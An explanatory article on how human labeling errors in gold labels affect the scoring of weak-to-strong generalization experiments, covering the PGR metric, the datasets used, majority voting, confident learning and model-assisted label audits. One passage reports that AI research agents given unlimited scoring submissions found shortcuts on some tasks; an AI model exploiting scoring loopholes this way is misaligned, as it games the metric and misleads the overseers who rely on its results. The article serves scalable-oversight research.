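# Human labeling errors in the gold labels used to score weak-to-strong experiments

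## How a weak-to-strong experiment uses human labels

A weak-to-strong experiment uses current AI models to study whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves. Researchers train a large language model on answers from a smaller, less accurate model, then measure how much more accurate the large model is than the smaller one. They need an answer key to measure this. In most versions of the experiment, people wrote the key, and some of their answers are wrong.

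Weak-to-strong experiments grew out of a worry about how developers train assistants such as ChatGPT. Human raters compare a model's outputs, and training reinforces what the raters prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback). This works as long as the raters can tell good output from bad. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) gave the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. No rater could reliably judge whether the code does what the user wanted or whether it is safe to run. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) still opens with the same problem. It is hard to test directly because people can't score the results of a task they can't judge. Burns and colleagues therefore used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman model, on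 tasks where people know the answers, or at least have written answers down.

### Three models and one fraction

The *weak supervisor* is a small pretrained model that the researchers finetune (train further for one task) on the dataset's own labels. It then labels new items and makes some mistakes. The *strong student* is a large pretrained model that they finetune on those labels. The *strong ceiling* is another copy of the large model, which they finetune on the dataset's own labels to see how well it can do without the weak supervisor's mistakes.

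The student might simply copy its supervisor, mistakes included, since that is literally what the training asks of it. But a large model may already have picked up the task in pretraining, and then even poor labels could be enough to bring the ability out. Burns and colleagues measure where the student lands with a fraction, the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

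Each term is usually an accuracy on a held-out test set. PGR is 0 if the student does no better than its supervisor and 1 if it matches the ceiling. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level supervisor.

In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026), the weak supervisor (GPT-2) scored 64.7% on SciQ, a set of science questions. The student (Qwen-14B) scored 77.9% and the ceiling was 93.4%, so the student gained 13.2 of a possible 28.7 points, a PGR of 0.46. With a better supervisor, which scored 83.8%, the student reached 88.1%. PGR was almost the same, at 0.45, but the whole gap was only 9.6 points. One extra point of student accuracy therefore adds about 0.03 to PGR in the first case and about 0.10 in the second.

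The fraction can fall below 0 or exceed 1. On the reading dataset BoolQ, one of the training methods that Lang and colleagues compared left the student performing worse than its supervisor, with a PGR of −0.11. In the other direction, *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) reports students that beat the strong reference by 0.11 points on average. If the supervisor already matches the ceiling, there is no gap to recover. The research group EleutherAI, which repeated the experiment with open models, dropped four datasets because all three models scored almost perfectly on them.

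### Where the gold labels enter

A dataset's *gold label* for an item is the label it records as correct, usually one that people wrote or approved. The *true label* is the answer that is actually correct. An item has a *label error* when the two differ. A model's *measured accuracy* is the share of test items on which it matches the gold label, and its *true accuracy* is the share on which it matches the true label. Every accuracy in the PGR formula is a measured accuracy, so PGR compares models by how often they agree with the gold labels. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) explains a PGR of 1 to general readers as the best the strong model could possibly do, which is accurate only if the gold labels are true.

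Weak-to-strong experiments first use gold labels to train the weak supervisor. Burns and colleagues split each language dataset in half, keeping items that share a question or premise in the same half. They finetuned the supervisor, a small model, on the gold labels of one half, including any human errors in them, and then used its predictions on the other half to train the student.

The strong ceiling model also trains on gold labels. Burns and colleagues intuitively describe its performance as everything the strong model knows. If the gold labels contain mistakes that a model can learn, its performance will reflect those mistakes as well as the model's knowledge.

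Then comes the test set, where gold labels decide the score of all three models at once.

Burns and colleagues also use gold labels to decide when to stop training, which they call cheating. A student that trains too long on weak labels can start to learn its supervisor's mistakes. For the language tasks, the honest rule is to stop when the student agrees best with the weak labels on held-out items, and the cheating rule is to stop when it scores best against the gold labels of the test set. On these tasks, cheating raised PGR by 15 percentage points compared with training to the end and by 10 compared with honest stopping. In reward modeling, where a model learns to predict which of two replies a person prefers, the gain was about 5 points. Burns and colleagues report these figures separately and say that such a stopping rule is not a valid method.

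Researchers also use human labels, less visibly, to choose a method. They try an idea, check its PGR, and keep or drop it. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents do this and let them submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. On a dataset of chat preferences, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97, while two of the researchers had reached 0.23 by hand. Some agents also found shortcuts on other tasks. In mathematics, one noticed that the most frequent answer to a problem was often correct. Such a search could also exploit a regular pattern in the label errors.

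The student is the only model that never trains on gold labels. In EleutherAI's data splits, the supervisor's training set and the test set have gold labels, while the student's training set and the validation set used to decide when to stop training have weak predictions. Human mistakes can still reach the student indirectly. The supervisor may learn them and pass them on, or the student may have seen similar questions with human answers in pretraining. Burns and colleagues think the second route is very likely for simple science questions like those in SciQ.

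The experiment uses a small model to represent the fallible human, but treats labels made by actual humans as correct.

### The datasets, and what their makers assumed

Burns and colleagues used 22 public language datasets, which fall roughly into these types:

| Type | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | BoolQ, CosmosQA, DREAM, MultiRC, QuAIL |
| Everyday and social common sense | HellaSwag, MCTACO, PIQA, Social IQa |
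| Science and qualitative reasoning | OpenBookQA, QuaRTz, SciQ |
| Ethics | ETHICS (justice, deontology, virtue, utilitarianism) |
| Inference, grammar, word sense, paraphrase | ANLI, CoLA, WiC, PAWS |
| Sentiment | SST-2, Twitter Sentiment |

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" converts its language tasks to yes/no tasks. A multiple-choice question becomes several items, each pairing the question with one candidate answer, and the model judges whether that answer is correct. The paper keeps equal numbers of right and wrong answers per question and randomly drops items where one class is too common, so that guessing scores 50%. The conversion also changes the error rate, since one wrong answer in the original key can mislabel more than one yes/no item. The paper also includes experiments on chess puzzles and reward modeling, and a small image experiment on ImageNet.

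According to a footnote in the paper, nobody will have ground truth labels for tasks that people cannot evaluate, but the experiments allow them "for scientific and evaluation purposes". The team also reports there that it checked students against ground truth many times while developing methods, but held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks.

The paper does not discuss whether the ground truth labels might contain errors. Its section on remaining disanalogies discusses two other issues at length. Future models may be better at imitating their supervisors, and today's models have already seen human-level answers in pretraining. An appendix gives the accuracy of the ground truth labels as 100%. It also grades an item's difficulty by the smallest model that consistently predicts its label. An item with an arbitrary wrong label would therefore look extremely hard rather than mislabeled,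 because good models would keep failing to predict that label.

### Wrong, ambiguous or contested

Calling a gold label wrong assumes that the item has a right answer. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, objected to making this assumption in every case, since people also label the same item differently because several answers are plausible or the question is subjective.

In natural language inference, a labeler decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. In one item, the first sentence says that "they" made little effort to convert the inhabitants of Asia, despite the Jesuit presence there. The second says that the Jesuit presence helped to convert local residents. One of four labelers plainly mislabeled the second sentence as following from the first. When the four later reviewed that label and its explanation, all of them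 rejected it, including the person who had written it.

Other items have more than one defensible answer. An example from *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) is "There is a bird in a cage that can talk." Grammatically, "that can talk" could describe either the bird or the cage, and a single careful reader can see both readings.

Informed people also disagree on some items. Chew and colleagues imagine two labelers who give opposite answers on whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive, each giving the same answer every time. They disagree because they have different standards for what counts as offensive, not because either made a slip.

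Measured accuracy counts every disagreement between the student and the gold label as an error. But a student should get credit for contradicting a plainly wrong label, and choosing the other reading of an ambiguous sentence shouldn't count against it. When the right answer is contested, the score only shows whether the student agrees with the view the dataset adopted.

The Jesuit item comes from *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), which presents a procedure for telling errors from legitimate variation. Four labelers worked through 500 inference items and gave a one-sentence reason for every label, for a total of 1,933 reasons. At least a month later, the same people judged every label and reason without being told whose it was. A label counted as an error if nobody who had given it stood by their own reason. Of 878 distinct labels, 129 were errors. After these were removed,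 the items still had an average of 1.5 labels each, so much of the disagreement was not error. The team drew its items from a pool that earlier labelers had already disagreed about, and it checked individual people's labels rather than finished gold labels, so these are not typical error rates. The study does show that error and variation can be distinguished, even in a task that, as *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) notes, researchers once considered objective.

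### Tasks that may have no true label

The ethics datasets face a more radical objection. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) points out that a benchmark needs some truth to compare answers with, and that philosophers dispute whether ethics has any. Moral realists hold that moral properties exist, while non-cognitivists hold that a moral claim is more like an exclamation, neither true nor false. If realism is mistaken, the argument goes, there is nothing to benchmark ethics against, and a gold label that calls an excuse "valid" cannot be wrong, because it could not have been right either.

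Such labels can be read as records of what people accept. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) grants that this may be the closest an anti-realist can get to measuring ethical behavior, but criticizes researchers for often presenting these sociological facts as facts of ethics. The criticism is fair, and labels are easier to check when they are explicitly defined as sociological facts. A label that means "most people in this group would call the excuse reasonable" is false if most of them would not. A single labeler who has an unusual view or misreads the scenario can therefore record a wrong label, and the student's answer could be closer to the majority view than that label is.

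Error can also mean failing one's own standard. Weber-Genzel and colleagues define it that way, and Chew and colleagues use a statistical model in which each labeler has a personal truth and sometimes gives a label that doesn't match it. Someone who rejects their own label on a second reading has either made a mistake in this sense, whatever the status of moral facts, or changed their mind, and the test can't distinguish the two. Neither definition of error supports the claim that a student has become morally more accurate than people in general, because a high PGR on such a dataset means that the student recovered people's verdicts.

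The objection applies to the four ETHICS datasets and perhaps to parts of Social IQa, but not to SciQ. Even on ETHICS, high agreement may have little to do with moral judgment. EleutherAI dropped four datasets, including three ETHICS datasets on which even its half-billion-parameter supervisor scored above 0.999, where 1 means perfect separation of yes from no. Some regularity in how people wrote or processed the items seems more likely than moral insight to explain these scores.

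### Random and systematic errors

How much damage a label error does depends on whether a model can predict it from the item. Nothing in the item predicts a *random* label error, while a *systematic* label error follows a pattern in the items that a model can learn.

Burns and colleagues showed that a student's accuracy depends on the kind of mistakes its weak supervisor makes, as well as how many. In one test on SciQ, they trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal features and gave the supervisor only a subset of the student's features. The student could therefore reproduce any mistake its supervisor made, and it largely did, ending up little more accurate than the supervisor. When they instead trained the student on gold labels with a random selection flipped, at the same error rate, it became far more accurate than its labels. They also tried flipping the labels of the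 longest prompts, and students quickly learned that pattern. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove that, for linear learners, the student inherits the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. In their example, supervisors with the same average squared error of 5 leave the student with an error of 3 in one case and 6 in another.

The same mechanism can also apply to human mistakes, not just a small model's. The weak supervisor and the ceiling model could both learn human mistakes that follow a pattern, while random ones would mostly average out in training and remain only as noise in the test set.

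Chew and colleagues divide labeling error into the difficulty of the item, the lasting habits of the labeler, and momentary slips, such as those caused by tiredness. They fitted a model of this kind to the VariErr labels and found that departures from the consensus varied most from item to item, less between labelers, and least between rounds. The odds of a departure were about nine times higher on ambiguous items, though this figure is partly circular because they identified ambiguity from the same labels. Errors that cluster on certain items may also be hard for a model to predict, and sentence length and word overlap were almost no help in predicting where people would go wrong. A pretrained language model may still be able to find a pattern in the meaning of the items.

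## How human mistakes get into gold labels and how audits find them

Mistakes can enter gold labels at each stage of preparing a dataset. For most gold labels, researchers first write instructions and recruit annotators to follow them, often through a crowdsourcing site such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where workers earn a small sum per task. The annotators either label existing texts or write new questions and answers. The researchers then combine several annotators' answers into one label, and later users may convert the dataset to another format.

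### From the instructions to the released label

Written instructions rarely cover every case. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026), which is mainly about language models as annotators, points out that human coders supplement the written rules with training, discussion and tacit conventions. If a tacit convention is wrong, everyone who shares it makes the same mistake, and a later reader of the published instructions can't tell that the convention existed.

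Annotators also imitate the examples in their instructions. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) analyzed the instructions for 14 datasets, including five that Burns and colleagues used (CosmosQA, MCTACO, MultiRC, PIQA and SciQ). The instructions contained about eight examples on average, and 73% of those examples shared one short word pattern. The same patterns appeared in about 60% of the items that annotators wrote. All six SciQ examples had "what" followed by an auxiliary verb, as in "What is", and so do 84% of the questions in the dataset. That could be how people normally ask about science, but when the team compared items written with and without seeing examples for two other datasets, the dominant pattern was much rarer without them.

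The finding shows how closely annotators follow a handful of examples. Repeating a phrase isn't a label error, since a "What is" question can have a correct answer, but a mistake in an example could presumably spread in the same way, though Parmar and colleagues didn't test that.

Annotators are the next source of mistakes, and a dataset often has few of them. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) reports that 84 people wrote 5,457 questions in OpenBookQA, another of the weak-to-strong datasets, and that one person wrote 24% of them. Each question was based on a science fact, so a writer who misunderstood the fact could produce a fluent question with a wrong answer key.

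Geva and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, to predict who wrote each question. It identified the most productive OpenBookQA author with an F1 score of 0.8 (F1 combines the share of that author's questions it caught with the share of its predictions that were right). Another BERT model, trained to answer the questions, improved from 52.2% to 56.4% when its input included the author's identity. On questions by authors who were absent from training, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random split of the same size. To test whether those authors had simply written harder questions, the researchers moved some of each productive author's questions into the training set. Accuracy on that author's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points, which is hard to explain by difficulty alone. The same step made little difference on MNLI, an inference dataset with 380 authors and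 about 400,000 items.

These experiments measured writing habits, not mistakes. But a model that can recognize a prolific author could also learn that author's recurring mistakes, and a random split puts the author's questions in both the training and test sets.

Some annotators are careless. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, paid Mechanical Turk workers to judge whether a short text was factually consistent with a source. The researchers rejected 1,163 of 2,363 submissions, mostly because the worker's explanation was meaningless, copied, or inconsistent with the answer. Even in the accepted work, agreement between workers was barely above chance (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.07, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The team deliberately set low entry requirements, so these workers represent the low end of annotator quality. Many datasets use annotators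 who were trained or passed a test.

Other gold labels come from people who weren't trying to label data. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describe how the IMDB dataset of movie reviews takes its labels from the reviewers' star ratings. A review is labeled positive if the reviewer gave the film at least 7 stars out of 10 and negative if the reviewer gave 4 or fewer. If someone writes a review full of complaints but gives the film 8 stars, the review is labeled positive even though its text is negative.

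Mistakes can also enter after the annotators have finished. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) traces wrong labels in newer benchmarks to mechanical labeling rules and to errors copied from older datasets. In one item about business etiquette in Japan, the answer marked as better states that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. Land and Bikel attribute that label to an automatic judge that favored long answers. Mistakes in GSM8K, a set of school math problems, reappear in benchmarks that later researchers built from it, sometimes in many variants, because nobody rechecked the source.

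### What a majority vote removes

The usual protection against individual mistakes is to ask several people and take the majority answer. Suppose five annotators answer a yes/no question independently and each is right with probability 0.8. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are:

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 ≈ 0.942

Five annotators who are each right 80% of the time therefore produce a correct label on 94.2% of items, and nine would do so on 98.0%.

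The benefit of majority voting depends on annotators making their mistakes independently. Suppose a tenth of the items contain a phrase that 70% of people misread. On those items, each annotator is right only 30% of the time, a majority of five is right 16.3% of the time, and a majority of nine is right 9.9% of the time. Extra votes make these labels worse because they make the common misreading more likely to win.

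Voting also changes the kind of errors that remain. If each annotator is still 80% accurate overall, each is right about 86% of the time on the nine-tenths of items without the misleading phrase. For a single annotator, 35% of the errors fall on the tenth with the phrase. A vote of five lowers the overall error rate from 20% to 10.5%, but about 80% of the remaining errors fall on that tenth. If a model can detect the phrase, most of the remaining label errors are systematic.

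In Nahum and colleagues' study, 37.9% of the items that all three crowd workers called consistent were "inconsistent" according to both the original label and the team's checked label. The workers had apparently all missed the same sort of detail. The two experts who checked the labels also missed some. When they discussed their disagreements, 69% of the resulting label changes were from "consistent" to "inconsistent", because one expert had found a problem that the other had overlooked. On a task like this, an annotator who disagrees with the majority may well have read more carefully.

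Even a unanimous vote doesn't prove that an item has only one defensible answer. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) describes 12 MNLI items that were meant to catch inattentive workers. All five original annotators had agreed on each item, but the new annotators, at least ten per item, disagreed even on these items for legitimate reasons.

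### Confident learning

Having experts recheck a whole dataset is expensive, so most large audits use a model to choose which labels people should look at. One common way to choose them is confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) set out in *Confident Learning*. It needs only the existing labels and a classifier that outputs probabilities:

1. Divide the data into parts. Train the classifier on all parts but one, predict the part left out, and repeat until every item has a prediction from a classifier that never saw that item's label.
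2. For each class *j*, take the items labeled *j* and average the probability that the classifier gives to *j*. This average is the threshold *t*ⱼ.
3. Look at each item labeled *i*. If the classifier gives some other class *j* a probability of at least *t*ⱼ, count the item as "labeled *i*, probably *j*". If several classes pass their thresholds, use the most probable one.
4. Scale the counts so that they match the number of items with each label. The share of items whose probable class differs from their label is the estimated error rate.
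5. Rank all items by the probability of the given label minus that of the best alternative. Flag the lowest-ranked items, as many as the estimated error rate implies.

The thresholds correct for a classifier that is more confident about some classes than others. Suppose it gives "positive" an average probability of 0.9 on reviews labeled positive, but gives "negative" an average of only 0.7 on reviews labeled negative. A review labeled positive then counts as a probable error if "negative" gets 0.75, which is above the average for that class, but a review labeled negative does not count if "positive" gets 0.85, which is below the average for that class.

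The method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the item's true class. Annotators may mistake leopards for jaguars more often than for bathtubs, but every leopard is assumed to be equally likely to be mislabeled. The paper proves that the method finds the label errors exactly if this assumption holds and the classifier meets some conditions. A misleading phrase in a tenth of the items violates the assumption because it makes those items much more likely to be mislabeled than others in the same class.

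Northcutt and colleagues used confident learning to flag likely label errors in ten widely used datasets, six of images, three of text and one of audio. Five Mechanical Turk workers then reviewed each flagged item alongside typical examples of its given label and of the label the classifier predicted. They could choose either label, both or neither, and weren't told which was the original. An item counted as an error if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with its given label. For the two largest datasets, workers checked only a sample of the flagged items.

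On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flags as errors. Error rates ranged from 0.15% for MNIST's handwritten digits to about 10% for QuickDraw, a collection of doodles, and averaged at least 3.3% across the ten datasets. Among the text datasets, the rates were 1.1% for newsgroup posts, 2.9% for IMDB and 3.9% for Amazon reviews.

In these figures, an item counts as an error even if the workers can't agree on a better label. Of the 725 IMDB reviews counted as errors, 552 had no majority for any answer. A majority chose the opposite label for only 173, or 0.7% of the dataset. Across the nine datasets the paper breaks down, the workers agreed on a replacement for slightly less than half of the confirmed errors. Many of the rest are probably mixed reviews or unclear pictures. So the 3.3% is better read as the share of labels that fail a recheck than as the share that are plainly wrong.

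### Disagreement with language models

Confident learning trains a classifier on the dataset being checked. Nahum and colleagues instead asked general-purpose language models to relabel the items, without training them on the task's labels. They used four datasets in which each item pairs a source text with a second text, and the label records whether the second is consistent with the first. One of them, PAWS, is also used in the weak-to-strong experiments.

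They took 160 items from each dataset and gave each one to GPT-4 and PaLM2, using four differently worded prompts per model. For each prompt, they recorded the probabilities the model assigned to "consistent" and "inconsistent", then averaged these over models and prompts. The answer with the higher average became the ensemble's label, and that average became the ensemble's confidence. Where this label differed from the original, two experts, both authors of the paper, judged the item separately without seeing either label, then discussed their disagreements. Where the two labels matched, the team kept the original without checking it.

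| Dataset | Ensemble disagrees with original label | Original label wrong | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM (summaries) | 39.4% | 16.9% | 11.6% |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 34.4% | 21.2% | 15.8% |
| VitaminC (fact checking) | 17.5% | 8.1% | 4.4% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 22.5% | 6.2% | 3.0% |

In the source text of one PAWS item, David was born in Coventry with his twin Charles. In the second text, Charles is his "twin father", but the original label marks the two texts as paraphrases. The ensemble gave that label a probability of 0.04. A person skimming two nearly identical sentences could easily miss the extra word.

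The ensemble disagreed with the original label on 182 of the 640 items, and the original label was wrong in 84 of those cases. The experts upheld the human label in the rest, so replacing every disputed label would have introduced more errors than it fixed. When the ensemble was more than 95% confident in a different label, however, more than two-thirds of the original labels were wrong. Larger ensembles also found errors more reliably than smaller ones.

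These error rates depend heavily on the judgment of two experts, who initially agreed on 76% of items and on 93% after discussion. Some of the items they disagreed on may have had no single right answer. The experts saw neither label, which at least kept them from deferring to the models.

With many more models, an auditor can also look at which ones disagree with a label. Land and Bikel collected answers from 114 models on almost 21,000 benchmark items. Better models should match a correct label on a hard item more often than worse ones do, so a label is suspect if better models match it less often. Land and Bikel fit two curves to each item, one in which a very able model almost always matches the label and one in which it almost never does, and flag the item if the second curve fits better. GPT-5.4, summarizing the assessments of other strong models, judged 81% of the 874 flagged items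 to be wrong or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. Land and Bikel acknowledge that this judge isn't independent of the disagreement they were measuring. They also warn that strong models sometimes give the same plausible wrong answer, which looks like a label error in the data. They recommend using the flags only to decide what people should review.

Copies of a single model are even less independent. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) reports an audit of MedCalc, a set of medical calculation problems, by five copies of the same AI agent. At least four of the five flagged the label as suspicious on 279 of 1,047 test items (26.6%). Physicians carried out seven reviews at that stage and agreed there was an error in every one. This result is encouraging, but the sample is very small. Using five copies also offers little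 protection against a mistake that the agent makes every time.

### What the audits leave out

Both main methods can find an error only if a model disagrees with the label, so it is usually reasonable to treat their results as lower bounds.

Confident learning is particularly bad at finding systematic errors. Suppose annotators regularly label sarcastic praise as positive. Confident learning checks each label against the prediction of a classifier trained on other parts of the data, so the classifier can't memorize a single mistake. But those other parts contain the same mistake on other sarcastic reviews, so the classifier learns to predict "positive" for them too, and the wrong labels aren't flagged.

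A language model that hasn't trained on the dataset avoids this problem but may have picked up the annotators' misconception from its pretraining text. It may also have seen the dataset itself. Nahum and colleagues note that a model that had memorized the labels would tend to repeat their errors, so the audit would miss more of them. The lower ends of their intervals in the table above account for the chance involved in drawing 160 items, but not for wrong labels that the ensemble accepted.

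A few studies have checked items that a model didn't flag. Northcutt and colleagues had experts inspect 1,000 random ImageNet images that confident learning hadn't flagged, and the experts found a problem with 16% of them. Because 89% of the images were unflagged, this raised ImageNet's estimated error rate from 6% to about 20%. The flags were still useful, since a flagged image was 2.6 times as likely to have a problem. But most of the problems in the unflagged images were mild. The given label and another label were both right for 9.1% of these images, and another label should have replaced the given one for only 3.2%.

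By a similar calculation, Land and Bikel's 3% problem rate among about 18,000 unflagged items comes to roughly 550 problem items, compared with about 700 among the flagged ones. The items that a model flags may also differ from those that people find doubtful. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) compared the two on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, and found that the errors flagged by confident learning matched poorly with those that people recognized.

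Human review of the items can find far more errors. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) reports annotation errors in about 42% of the items in two datasets that pair English sentences with translations into formal logic, after people verified 275 items from one and 100 from the other. A logical formula offers many more opportunities for a mistake than a yes/no label, so rates that high are unlikely in SciQ or BoolQ.

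The checkers also make mistakes, which can raise or lower an estimate. One ImageNet picture has the gold label "tick". The classifier proposed "scorpion", and the Mechanical Turk workers accepted it. The animal is a camel spider, so the workers were right to reject "tick", but the "corrected" label is also wrong.

### Corrections that favor the auditing model

An audit that checks only disagreements can also distort comparisons between models, even if its human checkers never make a mistake. Suppose 100 of 1,000 yes/no items have wrong gold labels. Models A and B each answer 850 items correctly, including 800 of the 900 correctly labeled items. On the 100 mislabeled items, A repeats the wrong label on the first 50 and B on the other 50.

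An auditor then uses A to find errors. A disagrees with the gold labels on the second 50 items, so experts review those items and correct the labels. A agrees with the wrong labels on the first 50, so nobody reviews those items.

| | True accuracy | Score on original labels | Score after an audit with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 85% | 85% | 90% |
| Model B | 85% | 85% | 80% |

A now gets credit for the 50 corrections as well as for the 50 mistakes it still shares with the gold labels, while B loses points on both groups. Although every correction was right, the two equally good models score ten points apart on the corrected labels. This example is extreme, and the gap would be smaller with real models because they tend to make many of the same mistakes.

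The same problem arises when researchers evaluate medical tests. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, advises against discrepant resolution, in which researchers compare a new diagnostic test with an older, imperfect one, settle only the disagreements with a third test, and then recalculate the new test's accuracy. Two tests that agree may both be wrong, and the FDA's guidance describes no valid way to estimate accuracy from the disagreements alone, even if the third test is perfect. Settling the disagreements can show which of the two tests is right more often, but not by how much. For an unbiased estimate, researchers must also check at least some of the cases in which the tests agree. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, also finds that statisticians typically don't recommend discrepant resolution.

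Nahum and colleagues' audit has the structure the FDA warns about. GPT-4 and PaLM2 chose which items the experts reviewed, and the team then scored both models, among others, on the resulting labels. Northcutt and colleagues likewise used a ResNet-50 image classifier to flag suspect ImageNet labels and later included ResNet-50 when they compared models on the corrected labels. People checked the individual corrections, so this overlap doesn't cast doubt on them, but it makes the scores of the models that flagged the labels less trustworthy than the corrections.

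In a weak-to-strong experiment, the obvious model for flagging possible label errors is the most capable one available, which is likely to be the strong ceiling or a closely related model. Correcting the labels it flags would tend to raise the strong models' scores relative to the weak supervisor's, which would change the gap the experiment measures.

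## Label errors found in the language datasets

At least three of the 22 language datasets in the original weak-to-strong experiments have a published estimate of how many gold labels are wrong: roughly 5% for BoolQ, 6.2% for PAWS (from an audit by Nahum and colleagues) and 1% for HellaSwag. The BoolQ and PAWS estimates come from small samples, and the HellaSwag estimate relies on the judgment of one language model. For several other datasets, researchers have collected examples of wrong labels without measuring how common they are, or have counted other flaws, such as ambiguous questions.

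Burns and colleagues replaced the dataset names in their plots with numbers in a random order, for confidentiality. Even with error rates for every dataset, readers couldn't match a dataset's error rate to its PGR.

### Why human accuracy is not an error rate

Many datasets come with a human score, which measures how often new people's answers match the gold labels. On BoolQ, where the task is to answer a yes/no question from a short passage, the score is 89%. When an answer and a label disagree, either could be wrong, so the share of wrong labels is not necessarily 11%.

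Suppose that a share *e* of the gold labels is wrong and that the new people are wrong on a share *h* of the items, independently of the labels. On a yes/no question, an answer matches the label if both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − *e*)(1 − *h*) + *eh*

An agreement of 89% could mean that the labels were perfect and the people were wrong 11% of the time, or the reverse. It also fits many combinations in between, such as errors in 4.5% of the labels and 7.1% of the people's answers. If the labelers and the people tend to misread the same passages, more than 11% of the labels could be wrong, because a shared mistake counts as agreement.

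The human score also depends on how researchers tested people. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined the human scores for SuperGLUE, a collection of language tasks that includes BoolQ, MultiRC and WiC. On BoolQ, five crowd workers voted on each of 100 items, about 3% of the test set. On WiC, where the task is to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the score of 80% is an average over individual annotators, without voting. On MultiRC, a reading task, four native speakers voted on every item and got an F1 score of 81.8. Declerck and colleagues call the remainder an "18.2% human error rate", but subtracting an F1 score from 100 doesn't even give the share of answers that differed from the gold labels.

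### BoolQ, MultiRC and WiC

*BoolQ* (2019), the paper that introduced the dataset, estimates how accurate the annotators who made the gold labels were. Three of the paper's authors answered 110 randomly chosen questions and checked the annotators' answers against their own. The annotators were right 90% of the time, which the team considered good enough to release labels from one annotator each. The 89% human accuracy figure in SuperGLUE measures how often other people's answers matched those labels.

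The annotators' answers differed from the authors' on 11 of the 110 questions. In five cases the annotator had misunderstood the passage, and the other six were ambiguous or debatable. Counting only the five misunderstandings as errors, 4.5% of the labels were wrong, though with so few questions the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5% to 10%.

*Do Answers to Boolean Questions Need Explanations?* (2021) later reported a similar result. Five annotators marked the sentences in BoolQ passages that supported a "yes" or a "no". On 16 questions, 6.5% of those that all five worked on, the majority's answer was the opposite of the original. Some of these questions may be debatable rather than mislabeled, so this figure is compatible with the earlier one.

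Declerck and colleagues give several examples of bad BoolQ labels. In one, the question is whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel, and the gold label is "yes", although shower gel is described in the passage as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo. In another, the question is whether a player can be substituted twice in football. The passage is about how many substitutions a team can make, and the label is again "yes", apparently because the annotator confused the team with the player.

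Some of their examples are less convincing than others. They dispute the label "yes" for whether a redback spider's bite can kill, arguing that the passage contains no evidence of it. But according to the passage, nobody has died from a bite since an antivenom became available, which suggests that people died before then.

Some labels in MultiRC contradict each other. Each question has several candidate answers, each labeled true or false. For a question about what changes an object's motion, "Mass of the object" is labeled true and "The object's mass" is labeled false. For a question about the age at which an art collector died, the passage gives 81. "At the age of 81" and "80 years old" are labeled true, but "81" and "80" are labeled false. Because each age is labeled both true and false, at least two of these four labels must be wrong, regardless of the passage. Checking paraphrased answers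 for consistency would be a quick way to find such errors, since nobody has to reread the passage.

WiC is harder to judge because its labels depend on how WordNet, VerbNet and Wiktionary, which supply its example sentences, divide a word into senses. The annotators who tested the dataset saw no definitions, because its creators expected the sentences alone to make the difference between senses clear. When 25 people at a conference in Copenhagen tried six items, most disagreed with the gold label on three of them. For example, "fall" is labeled as having the same meaning in "Fall asleep" and "She fell to pieces after she lost her work", but 17 of the 24 people who answered thought the meanings were different.

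Six items are far too few to estimate an error rate, and the three disputed ones also appear in the paper's list of problematic examples. Whether the label for "fall" is wrong depends on what a WiC label is supposed to record. It may be correct if labels record the dictionary's division of senses, but it's probably wrong if they record what a competent reader would say, and a student that reads the sentences as most people do would then lose a point.

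### Social IQa: rating each answer separately

Each Social IQa item describes a social situation, asks a question about someone in it and offers three answers. The gold answer is the one that a majority of five annotators chose. In *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024) tested whether people also find the gold answer the most plausible when they consider each answer separately.

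They drew 125 questions at random and split each into three question-and-answer pairs. Five people rated each pair from 1 ("impossible") to 5 ("very likely"), and nobody rated more than one answer to the same question. The answer with the highest average rating differed from the gold answer on 28 of the 125 questions (22.4%).

In one of these questions, Ash retakes a test after failing it and redeems themselves, and the task is to choose how Ash will feel. The average ratings were 4.8 for "proud", 4.2 for "relieved" and 3.6 for "accomplished", but "proud" is not the gold answer. It's hard to call any of the three wrong. The ranking is also fragile, since "relieved" would have tied with "proud" if the one person who gave it a 2 had given it a 5.

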